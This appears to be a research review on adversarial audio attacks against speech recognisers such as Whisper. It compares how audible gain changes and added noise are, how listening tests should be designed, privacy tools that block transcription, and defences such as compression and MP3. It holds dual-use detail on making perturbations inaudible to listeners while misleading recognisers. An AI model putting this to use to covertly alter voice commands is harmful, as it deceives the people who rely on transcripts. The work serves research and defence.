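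A plot of these thresholds against the modulation rate, called a temporal modulation transfer function, shows that people hear slow fluctuations best and need deeper modulation as the rate rises. In *Temporal Processing and Speech Perception in Noise by Listeners with Auditory Neuropathy*, listeners with normal hearing detected modulations of 2 to 16 cycles per second at an average of −21 dB. That is a modulation depth m of about 0.09, or a gain swing of 1.6 dB from peak to trough. *Musical consonance* (2025), a review, gives a lower threshold, a depth of 2% to 5% for rates up to about 100 cycles per second, or a swing of 0.3 to 0.9 dB. The mildest tremolo in the robustness benchmark swung by 6 dB, so by either figure it would be obvious on a steady sound.

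Viemeister also found that people generally detect shallower modulation when it lasts longer, especially at slow rates. Overall loudness made little difference unless the noise was very quiet.

Listeners can detect silences of a few milliseconds. In *80 Hz auditory steady state responses (ASSR) elicited by silent gaps*, the shortest single gap listeners could detect in broadband noise averaged 2.76 milliseconds. The same paper cites thresholds of 6 to 8 milliseconds for tones between 400 and 1,000 Hz, and *Verification of a Mobile Psychoacoustic Test System* gives 3 to 6 milliseconds as normal for band-limited noise. Listeners detected shorter gaps when the gaps were repeated 80 times a second.

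Viemeister's model of hearing includes a stage that smooths the loudness of the incoming sound with a time constant of 2.5 milliseconds, which makes short dips shallower. If that smoothing acts on the gain envelope, a silence of 3 milliseconds becomes a dip of about 10 dB, and a 6 dB cut of the same length becomes a dip of less than 4 dB. A dip lasting 25 milliseconds, the length of a Whisper frame, keeps practically its full depth.

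### Why speech can hide a change

These thresholds come from sounds that hold steady until the experimenter changes them. The level of speech, in contrast, rises and falls by tens of decibels all the time, most strongly at the syllable rate of about 4 cycles per second. If the thresholds applied to speech, almost any useful perturbation would be audible.

Speech already has deep amplitude fluctuations, which make an added fluctuation harder to hear. *Musical consonance* reports that people can detect differences of 5% at a modulation depth of 5%, but need differences of 25% at a depth of 50%.

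Whether listeners hear an added fluctuation in loudness also depends on its rate. The hearing model in *Towards a generalized monaural and binaural auditory model for psychoacoustics* (Biberger and Ewert, 2021) sorts fluctuations by rate, using filters that are each about as wide as their centre rate. A filter centred on 4 cycles per second therefore responds to rates from roughly 2 to 6. In a model of this kind, one fluctuation hides another if both reach the same filter. Speech fluctuates most strongly at around 4 cycles per second, so it would hide an added tremolo at that rate more than one at 30.

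People are also worse at judging level when the surrounding sound fluctuates. In *Neural circuits underlying auditory contrast gain control and their perceptual implications*, eight listeners compared the levels of two short noises that came between rapidly changing chords. When the chords' contrast rose from 10 to 30 dB, the smallest noticeable difference in level rose by 38.8% on average. This effect is modest, and would raise a threshold of 1.5 dB to about 2.1 dB.

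Speech hides gain changes better in some places than in others. A long, steady "ah" is similar to a laboratory tone, so a 25-millisecond silence in the middle of it is likely to be obvious. The same silence next to a "t", which already contains a natural near-silence, may pass for part of the consonant. No single threshold in decibels can therefore separate audible gain changes from inaudible ones.

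### Clicks and pumping

Sometimes listeners notice a side effect, such as the click from an abrupt step in gain, rather than the change in loudness. Espinoza-Varas and colleagues noted that switching the level electronically in the middle of a word produces audible clicks, so they edited the sound files instead. They cut consonants out of words at points where the waveform was at zero, and moved the cut if they could still hear a click.

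The same problem affects laboratory measurements. *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing experiments, warns that the energy scattered by an abrupt edge can help listeners detect a short gap, which makes their hearing look sharper than it is. A shallow dip with abrupt edges could therefore be easier to notice than a deeper one with smooth ramps. The clicks from abrupt edges should stand out more in a vowel, whose high frequencies are weak, than in an "s", which is high-frequency noise.

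Audio engineers call it pumping when background sound audibly rises and falls as the gain changes. In a recording made in a café, each dip briefly turns down the clatter along with the voice. A voice naturally varies in loudness from one sound to the next, but a refrigerator's hum doesn't normally stop for a fortieth of a second and start again, so a dip is easier to notice in the hum. Loud speech covers much of the background, so pumping is easiest to hear in pauses and during faint consonants. Dips in pauses can therefore expose the edit even though they remove no speech. A recording with almost no background sound has little audible pumping.

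### Understanding speech with pieces missing

Listeners can often understand speech even when they plainly hear that it has been damaged. Miller and Licklider (1950), in *The Intelligibility of Interrupted Speech*, switched speech on and off at regular intervals. When the speech was on half the time and was interrupted about ten times a second, the change was obvious, but listeners still understood most of the words. Each silence lasted only about 50 milliseconds, so they heard at least part of most speech sounds. Much slower interruptions remove whole syllables or words and make speech harder to understand.

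Miller and Licklider also filled the gaps with noise. This made the speech sound smoother and more continuous, but listeners didn't understand any more of the words.

In *Perceptual Restoration of Missing Speech Sounds*, Warren (1970) took a recorded sentence and replaced the first "s" in "legislatures", and parts of the neighbouring sounds, with a cough. Nineteen of twenty listeners said that no speech sound was missing, and the other named the wrong one. Hearing the missing sound in this way is called phonemic restoration. It depends on a sound that could plausibly have covered the missing speech, and a silent gap doesn't produce the same illusion.

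Researchers still use both silence and noise to interrupt speech. *Cognitive and linguistic abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech* describes sentences that alternate between 250 milliseconds of speech and 250 milliseconds of silence or noise, with 10-millisecond ramps to prevent clicks.

Amplitude modulation therefore makes a missing consonant harder to hide. An attacker who adds sound can cover the gap with a cough, which suggests that speech continued behind it, but one who only changes the gain leaves the gap uncovered. Listeners may still work out the word from its context, but they are more likely to hear that something happened to the recording.

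### Masking thresholds and loud sounds

Attackers who add noise often rely on frequency masking. Qin and colleagues estimated the masking threshold, the level below which the speech should hide an added component, and penalised noise above it. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, took their thresholds from MP3 compression, where they determine what can be discarded from a recording.

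The same test calls a gain change inaudible if the difference between the two recordings is below the masking threshold. This is sound if the gain affects only components that the speech already masks, as in Wu and Rajan's Deletion method. It is unreliable for an ordinary gain envelope, which turns down the loud sounds that do the masking.

A simple calculation shows how wrong the test can be. Suppose a steady tone hides any added sound at its own frequency that is at least 8 dB weaker. Unrelated noise at that limit raises the total energy by about 0.6 dB, which few people would notice. Turning the tone down to 60% of its original amplitude, a cut of 4.4 dB, produces a difference signal of the same size, because the difference is an upside-down copy of the tone with 40% of its amplitude. Both changes pass the test, but the cut is more than twice the 2 dB that Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's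 listeners needed in whole sentences. It changes the level more than the noise does because the upside-down copy always weakens the tone, while unrelated noise sometimes strengthens it.

Turning down a loud sound also lowers the masking threshold around it. If the attacker uses a separate gain for each frequency band, cutting a strong component can make a faint, unaltered hiss at nearby frequencies audible. If all the bands share one gain, the hiss gets quieter too, but noise in the listener's room does not.

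Even for added noise, staying close to the masking threshold doesn't guarantee that listeners will miss the change. The searches by Qin and colleagues and by Ettenhofer and colleagues penalise noise above the threshold but don't forbid it, so some can remain. Ettenhofer and colleagues' listeners judged 44% of the pairs with masked noise to be identical, compared with 90% of the pairs that were identical.

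### What computed scores miss

Listening tests are slow, so many studies report a computed score instead. One such score, the SNR, can rank two attacks in the opposite order from listeners. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' tests, the noise shaped by the hearing model had an average SNR of 7.1 dB, compared with 22.7 dB for the simpler noise, so it had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech. But listeners ranked the shaped noise the best of four attacks, with an average rank of 1.18 against 2.58 for the simpler noise.

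SNR is also a poor measure of how audible a gain change is. It overstates the effect of a uniform cut in level and understates the loss of a faint consonant. It barely distinguishes a dip with smooth edges from one with abrupt edges, because the two differ only slightly in energy.

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) is a standard for rating telephone connections. It aligns the original and altered recordings in time and overall level, estimates how loud each would sound in frequency bands modelled on human hearing, and adds up the differences. It therefore rightly ignores a uniform change of gain. But it also partly compensates for gain that varies from frame to frame, and it penalises added sounds more heavily than missing ones. Both choices make sense for telephones, but they probably make PESQ penalise dips too lightly. Its score still fell steeply as the tremolo deepened,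 so it does detect dips to some extent.

STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) predicts how well people will understand the words. It divides the speech into 15 frequency bands and correlates the rise and fall of each band in the original and altered recordings over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. A constant gain doesn't affect a correlation, so a cut in level that lasts several seconds lowers the score only near its start and end. A short dip lowers the correlation locally, but averaging over the whole recording reduces its effect on the final score. Losing the "f" in "off" might barely change the score of a ten-second recording, though it could reverse the command. STOI also wasn't designed to predict whether a listener will hear a flutter in speech that remains intelligible.

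### Qin and colleagues' listening test

Qin and colleagues asked three separate questions about their masked noise, which makes their study a useful model. They recruited 80 people online, told them to wear headphones, and gave each person 20 tasks of one kind. Listeners could replay the recordings as often as they liked. A few tasks had obvious answers, and the researchers excluded three people who got them wrong. The tasks drew on 100 of the 1,000 recordings they had attacked, and they also tested Carlini and Wagner's noise for comparison.

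| Question and answer | Unaltered speech | Qin and colleagues' noise | Carlini and Wagner's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recording: "it contains noise" | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Two recordings: chose the original as more natural | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Two recordings: "they are identical" | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, and Qin and colleagues call their noise effectively imperceptible. The answers to the other two questions make that hard to accept without qualification. If we assume, as a rough model, that a listener either hears the noise or answers as if it weren't there, then people heard it in about 5% of cases on the first question, 32% on the second and 11% on the third. The noise was the same each time, but the questions differed in what listeners had to decide and whether they had the original for comparison.

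Listeners' answers also depend on the other recordings they hear in the session. In a second round, the researchers tested louder noise designed to survive playback in a room. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the recordings with the masked version of this louder noise. They reported it in only 6% of the unaltered recordings, down from 19% in the first round, presumably because the altered ones were so obvious. In the first round, listeners got slightly better at spotting altered recordings in the second half of the session, by about 3%.

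### Testing a gain change

For a gain change, the strictest practical test is a paired comparison with a hidden reference. The listener hears the original, labelled as such, then the original and the altered version in random order, and has to say which of those two differs from the first recording. Asking which recording sounds more natural is a weaker test, because a listener may hear the difference clearly and still prefer the altered version.

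Schönherr and colleagues used MUSHRA, another hidden-reference test, in which listeners rate the quality of several versions side by side. It suits comparisons between attacks that people can hear, but a listener may rate a recording highly and still be able to tell it from the original.

The experimenter has to match the levels, or listeners may pick the louder recording. The envelope that Cai and colleagues used as a backdoor trigger, with gains from 0.3 to 2.0, raises the average energy by about 2.3 dB, enough for many people to hear a change in overall loudness. Equal energy doesn't always mean equal loudness. In *Temporal modulation transfer functions in cochlear implantees*, Fraser and McKay (2012) found that, to six users of cochlear implants, modulated stimulation sounded louder than steady stimulation with the same average current. Fraser and McKay matched the loudness by ear and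 then varied the level at random. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer also varied the level from trial to trial, by up to 3 dB either way, but kept it the same within each pair apart from the gain they were testing.

Headphones matter because room echo fills in short dips in the sound and background noise masks them. The screen should not show the waveform. Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey showed a small picture of each recording, which was probably harmless when the change was added noise but could reveal a deep dip.

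Percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable, so researchers often convert them to d′ (d-prime), which measures how far apart two sounds are to a listener, in units of the random variation in the listener's impressions. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell the sounds apart. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer note that a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct when the listener has to choose one of two recordings, but only about 55% when the listener says "same" or "different". A score of 55% in the second task can therefore look like guessing even though the listener hears some difference.

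The number of trials determines what a listening test can rule out. With 16 paired comparisons, a listener needs at least 12 correct answers before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. Someone who can really pick the altered recording 60% of the time would reach 12 in only about one test in six, and the other tests would miss a real difference. An 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60% requires roughly 150 trials, and a rate of 55% requires about 620.

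The same caution applies to the 19% and 23% from Qin and colleagues' first question. If they divided the tasks evenly, each figure comes from about 170 answers. The true difference could then be anywhere from about 5 percentage points fewer reports of noise to 13 points more, and the range would be wider if answers from the same person tend to agree.

To support a claim that a change is inaudible, the researcher should decide before the test how small an effect would be negligible, then show that the true effect is smaller. If the limit is 55% correct in a two-way choice, and listeners score exactly 50%, or chance, it still takes about 270 trials to bring the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval below the limit. Individual results matter as well, because an average of 55% could mean that one listener in ten hears the change every time and the other nine are guessing.

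## Attack strength weighed against audibility

An attacker can nearly always cause more errors by making a change that is easier to hear, so comparing attacks by errors alone favours those whose designers allowed the most audible changes. For a fair comparison, researchers can adjust two attacks until listeners notice them equally often and then compare the errors, or adjust them until they cause equal errors and then compare how often listeners notice them.

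Researchers have to test each attack at several strengths, using the same recordings, recogniser and listeners throughout. In the invented results below, listeners heard an original recording and an altered version and tried to pick out the altered one, so guessing would give about 50% correct.

| Correct picks (invented) | Rise in WER, gain change | Rise in WER, added noise |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 points | 10 points |
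| 70% | 8 points | 15 points |
| 90% | 25 points | 20 points |

If the limit on audibility is listeners picking correctly 70% of the time, the noise is the stronger attack, but at 90% the gain change is stronger. The ranking also reverses when the attacks are compared at equal increases in word error rate (WER). For a 10-point rise, listeners would pick correctly 55% of the time with the noise and about 72% with the gain change. For a 20-point rise, the figures would be 90% and about 84%. Which attack is better therefore depends on how audible a change is acceptable. Both attackers also need the same knowledge of the recogniser and similar search time, or the comparison will partly measure those differences.

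### Why equal SNR is a poor match

Matching attacks by signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is much easier than running a listening test, but it doesn't make a gain change and added noise equally audible. All of these changes have an SNR of 20 dB:

- turning the whole recording down by 0.9 dB
- adding a steady hiss with a hundredth of the speech's energy
- silencing sounds that hold a hundredth of the speech's energy

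Few people would notice the 0.9 dB cut, and it would hardly affect a recogniser. The hiss is easy to hear in pauses. The silence might fall on an "f" and an "l" and make the recogniser get two words wrong.

Comparing attacks at equal SNR also does not account for how much gain change a listener would accept. At 35 dB, optimised noise can badly mislead Whisper while a gain change is too slight to matter, so a comparison at that SNR would make gain changes look useless. But listeners in a study by O'Reilly and colleagues preferred filtered speech to speech with added noise, even though the filter had changed the waveform far more.

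### What counts as a success

Many studies report a success rate, and the loosest definition counts any change in the transcript as a success. Under that definition, the rate depends heavily on the length of the recording. If an attack gave each word an independent 5% chance of being transcribed wrongly, it would succeed on 23% of five-word recordings and 64% of twenty-word recordings, even though the WER would be the same in both.

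*IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides chosen words in a recording, and its results show how much success rate and word error rate (WER) can differ. On LibriSpeech recordings, the system changed every transcript produced by the recogniser it was designed to fool, a success rate of 100%. The WER was 10.2%, so about nine words in ten were still right.

WER probably understates the harm here, because the system targets the words that matter most. A transcript can be 90% correct and still lack the name the speaker wanted to hide. To measure loss of meaning, researchers could list the facts in each recording and count how many a reader can recover from the transcript alone.

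### Different ways to spend the same audibility

An attacker who has decided how noticeable a change may be must still choose its shape. Few experiments have measured both recogniser errors and audibility for gain changes, so much of the argument for each shape is inference.

An attacker could make a few deep dips in amplitude or many shallow ones. At an SNR of 20 dB, they could silence frames that hold 1% of the signal's energy, or turn down frames that hold 85% of it by 1 dB. The evidence is better for deep dips. Wu and Rajan's search showed that silencing a single slice can change a transcript, and Abdullah and colleagues caused errors by deleting frames at random. But a deep dip in a vowel is easy to hear.

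Most listeners would probably not notice cuts of 1 dB, but each cut moves Whisper's features by only 0.025 on a scale that spans 2. Nobody seems to have shown that gain changes this small cause errors. The closest evidence that they might is Liu, Wan and Ding's finding that added noise can be quieter when it covers more of the samples, but their noise could take any shape, so the result may not apply to gain changes. Deep dips are probably better if people only need to follow the words. An attacker who wants the change to be inaudible has little choice but to try shallow ones.

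Very fast modulation is a poor choice against Whisper and recognisers of this kind, because Whisper's 25-millisecond frames smooth out fast changes. By calculation, when a shallow periodic envelope is applied to steady noise, the frame energies keep practically all of the fluctuation at 4 cycles per second, 91% at 20, 67% at 40 and 17% at 80.

Slow modulation reaches the features in full, and the natural rhythm of speech helps to hide it. However, it barely changes the contrast between neighbouring frames. A 6 dB swing changes the level from one frame to the next by at most about 0.8 dB at 4 cycles per second, compared with about 3 dB at 20. This suggests that rates of roughly 10 to 40 cycles per second would cause the most errors for a given depth, but listeners would also hear these rates more easily than slower ones. Miller and Licklider's listeners could still follow speech that was interrupted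 about ten times a second. The evidence on recognisers is thinner, since the tremolo benchmark tested only one rate.

**One gain for all frequencies or one for each band.** Separate gains have the strongest support. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer's typical listener noticed a change of 2.0 dB across all frequencies, but needed 6.7 dB when the change affected only one octave. On Whisper's scale, that is the difference between moving all 80 bands by 0.05 and moving fewer than a quarter of them by 0.17. The narrower change also alters the shape of the spectrum, which a single gain leaves intact. (The boosts lasted for whole sentences, so the ratio may differ for short cuts.)

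O'Reilly and colleagues provide the direct evidence that per-band gain can be effective and less noticeable than noise, although they attacked speaker verification. *ClearMask* (2025) combines frequency filtering with artificial reverberation to prevent voice cloning, another task where the words don't matter. It is still an inference that per-band gain has the same advantage over noise against transcription.

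### Added noise and rebuilt speech in 2026

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) first uses a network called WavLM to convert the recording into a sequence of features that describe the speech. Over 50 rounds, it adjusts these features, rather than the waveform, to make the small version of Whisper make mistakes, keeping the total adjustment within 10% of the features' size. A second network, called a vocoder, then turns the altered features back into sound.

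The attack raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.8% to 75.4%, while three automatic quality scores, all on scales up to 5, fell by less than 0.2. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%. When they heard the altered recordings without the originals, they found no noticeable distortion in 92% of them. When they compared the altered recordings with the originals, they heard no difference in 86% of pairs. The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same volunteers would hear no difference between two identical recordings. In Qin and colleagues' test, listeners judged identical recordings to be the same 85% of the time.

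The study also ran several added-noise attacks, all computed on Whisper-small. These are the results on that model without any defences.

| Attack | WER on Whisper-small |
|---|---|
| Noise from projected gradient descent (PGD) | 61.1% |
| Noise from a search with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 77.7% |
| A refined version of that search (VMI-FGSM) | 78.8% |
| One fixed sound placed before the speech (Muting Whisper) | 99.5% |
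| Altered features, rebuilt as speech | 75.4% |

Three of the noise attacks caused more errors than the rebuilt speech did, but the rebuilt speech was more effective on recognisers that the attacker had not used. On those, its WER was on average 26.6 points higher than that of the strongest rival. Its WER reached 53.0% on Whisper's large model and about 40% on two recognisers from other families.

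The comparison matches the attacks only loosely on audibility. For each attack, the researchers discarded any setting that scored below 2.5 on any of the three quality measures, then chose the remaining setting that caused the most errors. The chosen settings can still differ considerably in quality. The rebuilt speech scored at least 2.95 on every measure. If the noise attacks scored closer to 2.5, as seems likely for those that spread noise through the speech, matching quality more closely would favour the rebuilt speech even more.

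The March 2026 study *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* examined how audible attacks are when played through a loudspeaker. The researcher compared attacks computed with and without a penalty on audible noise, playing each ten times through a portable speaker and recording it on a laptop. WER here is measured against the attacker's chosen sentence, so a lower WER means a stronger attack.

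| Weight on audibility | Exact matches | WER against the chosen sentence | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1.0 hour |
| 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |

The attack became both more effective and less obvious, which surprised the researcher. This may be because the search ran more than eleven times as long. The program raised the weight only after the attack had worked in all of more than 700 simulated rooms, so the version with the penalty had far more rounds to become reliable. Running the search without the penalty for the same 11.5 hours would test this. The researcher did not confirm with a formal listening test that the noise was less obvious.

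*Beyond Waveform Robustness* has a similar result. Removing the penalties on jumpy features and on high-frequency energy lowered both the WER and the quality. A limit on audibility therefore doesn't always weaken an attack, and it can steer a search away from changes that would not work. The same might be true of a limit on how steeply a gain envelope rises and falls, but that is a guess.

### Systems that protect speech from transcription

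People who want to keep software from transcribing their calls face a similar trade-off. The listener may notice that something sounds odd, but must still be able to follow the words. Three recent systems take different approaches, and only some of their steps change the amplitude.

| System | Operation | Amplitude change? |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceSecure | Removes unvoiced stretches of speech | Yes, a gain of zero |
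| VoiceSecure | Removes inaudible frequencies | Yes, with separate gains by frequency |
| VoiceSecure | Reverses short pieces, adds echoes, shifts pitch and resonances | No |
| IO-RAE | Turns down chosen words | Yes |
| IO-RAE | Adds noise and hides recovery data in the samples | No |
| AudioShield | Rebuilds speech from altered internal codes | No |

#### AudioShield

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, designed AudioShield for live calls. An encoder turns the speech into a sequence of internal codes, the system adds a precomputed disturbance, and a decoder turns the result back into speech. The same disturbance works on any recording, so the system doesn't need to search for a new one during the call. Jin and colleagues computed the disturbance using DeepSpeech 2 and tested it on recognisers they had no access to.

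AudioShield was compared with three methods that add a ready-made noise to every recording. An attack counted as a success only if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong, a far stricter test than counting any change. The error figures below are for Google's speech service. NISQA is an automatic quality score, and the last column gives the average rating from 49 listeners. Both use a scale of 1 to 5.

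| Method | Success | WER | NISQA | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal noise, untargeted | 31.1% | 43.1% | 1.71 | 1.56 |
| Universal noise, two-stage search | 62.7% | 65.7% | 1.33 | 1.16 |
| AdvDDoS noise | 31.0% | 43.8% | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| AudioShield | 90.6% | 90.1% | 2.45 | 2.91 |

AudioShield caused more errors and also sounded better, so the comparison holds even though audio quality was not matched. It also worked against newer systems, with a word error rate of 96.8% on Whisper large-v3.

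The sound is still mediocre. With the disturbance's size limited to 0.5, speech scored 2.45 on NISQA, a rating of speech quality, compared with 3.99 for untouched recordings. Passing speech through the encoder and decoder without the disturbance gave 3.84, so most of the loss seems to come from the disturbance itself. Raising the limit to 0.6 lowered the score to 1.72, which leaves little room for a stronger disturbance. NISQA also doesn't measure how many words a listener understood.

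In a live test with ten recordings and four commercial services, AudioShield succeeded in 35 of 40 cases, and listeners rated the sound 3.12. AudioShield delayed the speech by about 0.4 seconds, compared with less than 0.01 seconds for the added-noise methods.

#### IO-RAE

IO-RAE comes closest to an amplitude-modulation perturbation. A program picks out the key words, a language model generates plausible replacements, and forced alignment locates the key words in the recording. The system then divides the samples of those words by up to 30, using larger divisors for louder passages. This attenuates the original words by up to 29.5 dB, which leaves them very faint.

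Next, the system adds noise that makes DeepSpeech transcribe the replacement. On LibriSpeech, this worked for 96.5% of recordings. The system also hides in the audio the information needed to reverse the process, so an authorised listener can recover a nearly perfect copy of the original.

Zhu and colleagues don't test attenuation without the noise, so their results don't show how much of the effect comes from turning the words down. The noise is substantial. On TIMIT, a collection of read sentences, the altered recordings had an SNR of −12.4 dB. Attenuation alone can't take the SNR below 0 dB, even if it silences the whole recording, so the rest must come from the noise.

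Recordings perturbed to mislead DeepSpeech also changed between 85.5% and 100% of transcripts on five other recognisers, with word error rates from about 11% to 30%. In a test on Google's service, all 50 transcripts changed. These success rates again count any transcription error as a success.

IO-RAE reports computed scores, including a PESQ of 3.02 on LibriSpeech, but no listening test. Unlike AudioShield, it is meant to hide the key words from human eavesdroppers as well as from machines. It would take two separate tests to find out whether people can still follow the rest of the sentence and whether they fail to make out the hidden words.

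#### VoiceSecure

*For Human Ears Only* (Shahid and Roy, 2025) presents VoiceSecure, a microphone module that alters speech before it reaches the phone or computer. An earlier description, *VoiceSecure* (Shahid, 2024), lists the operations in the table. Unvoiced sounds, such as "f", "s" and "t", are made without vibrating the vocal cords. Removing them from the kitchen-light sentence would take away the "f" of "off" and the "k", "tch" and "t" of "kitchen light". An optimiser sets the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping those that best confuse recognisers while preserving a computed intelligibility score.

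The main results in Shahid and Roy's *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025) are a WER of 52%, a speaker misidentification rate of 33% and intelligibility of 72%. The intelligibility figure is a STOI score, not the share of words that listeners understood. The appendix also cites a listening study as evidence that the speech is clear, but doesn't give the study's percentages.

These figures are for all the operations together, so they are weak evidence about the removal of unvoiced sounds alone. The reasoning behind that step is also doubtful, because *VoiceSecure* relies on the brain to fill gaps in sound, and a silent gap doesn't produce the illusion that Warren's cough did.

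### Why gain alone is unlikely to produce a chosen sentence

IO-RAE's two steps suggest that attenuation weakens the original word and noise supplies the new one. To make a recogniser transcribe "turn off the kitchen light" as "open the door", an attacker needs to create the spectral pattern of an "o" where the speaker said something else. A single gain per frame can't do that, because it doesn't change the shape of the frame's spectrum.

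An attack that sets one gain for every 25 milliseconds has only 80 gains to adjust in two seconds of speech, while Whisper represents those two seconds with 16,000 feature values. Eighty gains are far too few to make the recogniser output most sentences. Added noise can change all 32,000 samples. Setting separate gains for each frequency band allows more adjustments than a single gain but fewer than added noise. Per-band gains can reshape a vowel, but only from frequencies that the recording already contains.

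The exceptions are sentences that can be made by removing part of the original speech. Silencing two words turns "do not delete the file" into "delete the file", and a shorter dip might turn one word into a similar one. That can be a serious attack, though a listener would miss the same words. Within these limits, the attacker can choose only among the errors the recogniser is prone to make.

### Why people and machines differ

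In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, people got about one word in twenty wrong where Whisper-small got three in four wrong. One explanation is that recognisers rely on cues that people ignore, so an attacker can change those cues without affecting listeners. Another is that people are better at repairing damaged speech because they use context and have long experience of listening in noise.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about cues from model metamers, which are artificial sounds or pictures that a network treats as equivalent to natural ones. To make one from speech, the researchers recorded a network's response to the speech at one stage of processing, then adjusted a noise signal until it produced nearly the same response. The network still classified it the same way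 as the original speech, but when the researchers had matched a late stage, people often couldn't recognise the result at all.

The network had evidently kept enough information to produce its own answer but not enough for people to recognise the metamers. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so some of what the first network had learned to use or ignore was specific to it. These results support the idea that machines and people rely on different features of sound.

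It is indirect evidence about attacks, however. A metamer produces the same response in the network as the original sound but sounds different to people, whereas an adversarial recording changes the network's response without sounding different to people. Feather and colleagues found that a network that resists adversarial changes can still produce metamers that people fail to recognise, so one weakness doesn't reliably predict the other. Their speech networks also identified single words in short clips, so they had no decoder that could use the rest of a sentence.

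Optimised noise fits the cue explanation best. At an SNR of 35 dB, it obscures almost none of the speech, so listeners have little to fill in. Yet it causes errors in a recogniser that copes well with much louder random noise.

Deep dips in gain destroy information, so the ability to repair missing speech should matter more for them than for shallow changes. But large recognisers are now good at repair too, as Dissen and colleagues found when they tested Whisper large-v2 on speech with frames removed at random. If poor repair were the main weakness, dips would become less effective as recognisers improve. Shallow changes that exploit peculiar cues might remain effective.

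Researchers could separate the two explanations for gain changes by choosing the dips using one recogniser, then playing the same recordings to people and to other recognisers, both as whole sentences and as isolated words. If the dips work by removing information, people and all the recognisers should make more errors, especially on isolated words, which lack sentence context. Errors should rise in the original recogniser and few others if the dips exploit cues peculiar to it.

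## Detecting, undoing and resisting the perturbation

A defender who knows the gain envelope can undo it by dividing each sample by its gain. IO-RAE hides the data needed for this in the audio itself, and *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) trains two programs together, one to add speaker-disguising noise and one to remove it. A defender facing an unknown attacker has only the altered recording, in which a quiet stretch might be an attenuated vowel or the natural near-silence before a "t".

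Rounding can make even a known envelope impossible to reverse. After a 40 dB cut in a 16-bit file, samples of 260 and 340 both round to 3, and multiplying by 100 turns both into 300. Samples that round to zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

### Gain control and compression

A dynamic-range compressor reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds. The output of a 4:1 compressor rises by only 1 dB for every 4 dB the input rises above a chosen threshold. Automatic gain control does something similar more slowly, often over seconds, to keep a talker at a steady level. Nobody appears to have tested either as a defence against adversarial speech, so the figures here come from calculation.

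Suppose a vowel has a level of −20 dB, the compressor's threshold is −40 dB, and the attacker cuts 25 milliseconds of the vowel by 12 dB. The compressor normally turns this vowel down by 15 dB, but at the lower level inside the dip it would turn the sound down by only 6 dB. Once the compressor has fully adjusted, this 9 dB difference reduces the dip from 12 dB to 3 dB.

But the compressor needs time to adjust. The response time in this table is how long the gain takes to move 63% of the way to its new value.

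| Response time | Depth at the end of the dip | Excess level just after the dip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 3.1 dB | 8.9 dB |
| 25 ms | 6.3 dB | 5.7 dB |
| 100 ms | 10.0 dB | 2.0 dB |
| 1 second | 11.8 dB | 0.2 dB |

The last column shows that the speech is briefly too loud after the dip, because the compressor is still applying the higher gain when the vowel returns to full level. A fast compressor therefore replaces most of the dip with a short rise in level. At 5 milliseconds, it would also follow the individual cycles of a low voice, which last about 10 milliseconds, and distort them. Ordinary gain control is far too slow to affect a dip this short.

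Deeper cuts are harder to repair. A 30 dB cut takes the vowel below the threshold, where this compressor applies no reduction, and a 15 dB dip remains even after the compressor has fully adjusted. The compressor's output also needs a fixed 15 dB boost to restore the loudness of normal speech, which makes a faint hum in the pauses 15 dB louder relative to the vowel.

Compression also reduces contrasts in the speech itself, such as the short silence that helps to distinguish "split" from "slit". An attacker could exploit compression by making a vowel 8 dB louder, which would cause the example compressor to apply 6 dB more reduction. With a response time of 100 milliseconds, a consonant arriving 25 milliseconds after the vowel would still be 4.7 dB too quiet.

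### Why removing faint noise may not help

Many audio defences try to destroy a faint added signal while keeping the speech. This should work poorly against a slow gain change, which is part of the speech's own loudness:

- Resampling to 6,000 samples a second removes everything above 3,000 Hz. The remaining frequencies keep the dip.
- Smoothing replaces each sample with an average of its neighbours. Averaging five samples covers only 0.3 milliseconds, during which a slow envelope barely changes.
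- Lossy coding, such as MP3, discards sounds that people are unlikely to hear. A codec that reproduces the audible loudness of speech also reproduces an audible dip.
- Quantisation rounds samples to fewer levels, and may deepen the dip. With 6 bits, the levels are 1,024 apart. A sample of 1,000 rounds to 1,024, but after a 12 dB cut it is about 250 and rounds to zero.

These are predictions; the measurements are of added noise, and even those are mixed. In *ADAGIO*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) used Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech to make 500 adversarial recordings, then compressed them with MP3 or with AMR, a codec designed for speech.

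| Processing | WER, clean speech | WER, attacked speech | Exact target sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

Both codecs stopped the attacker from getting the chosen sentence, but the transcripts of the attacked speech remained poor, so an attacker who only wanted a garbled transcript would still have succeeded in many cases. AMR also raised the error rate on clean speech by almost 12 percentage points.

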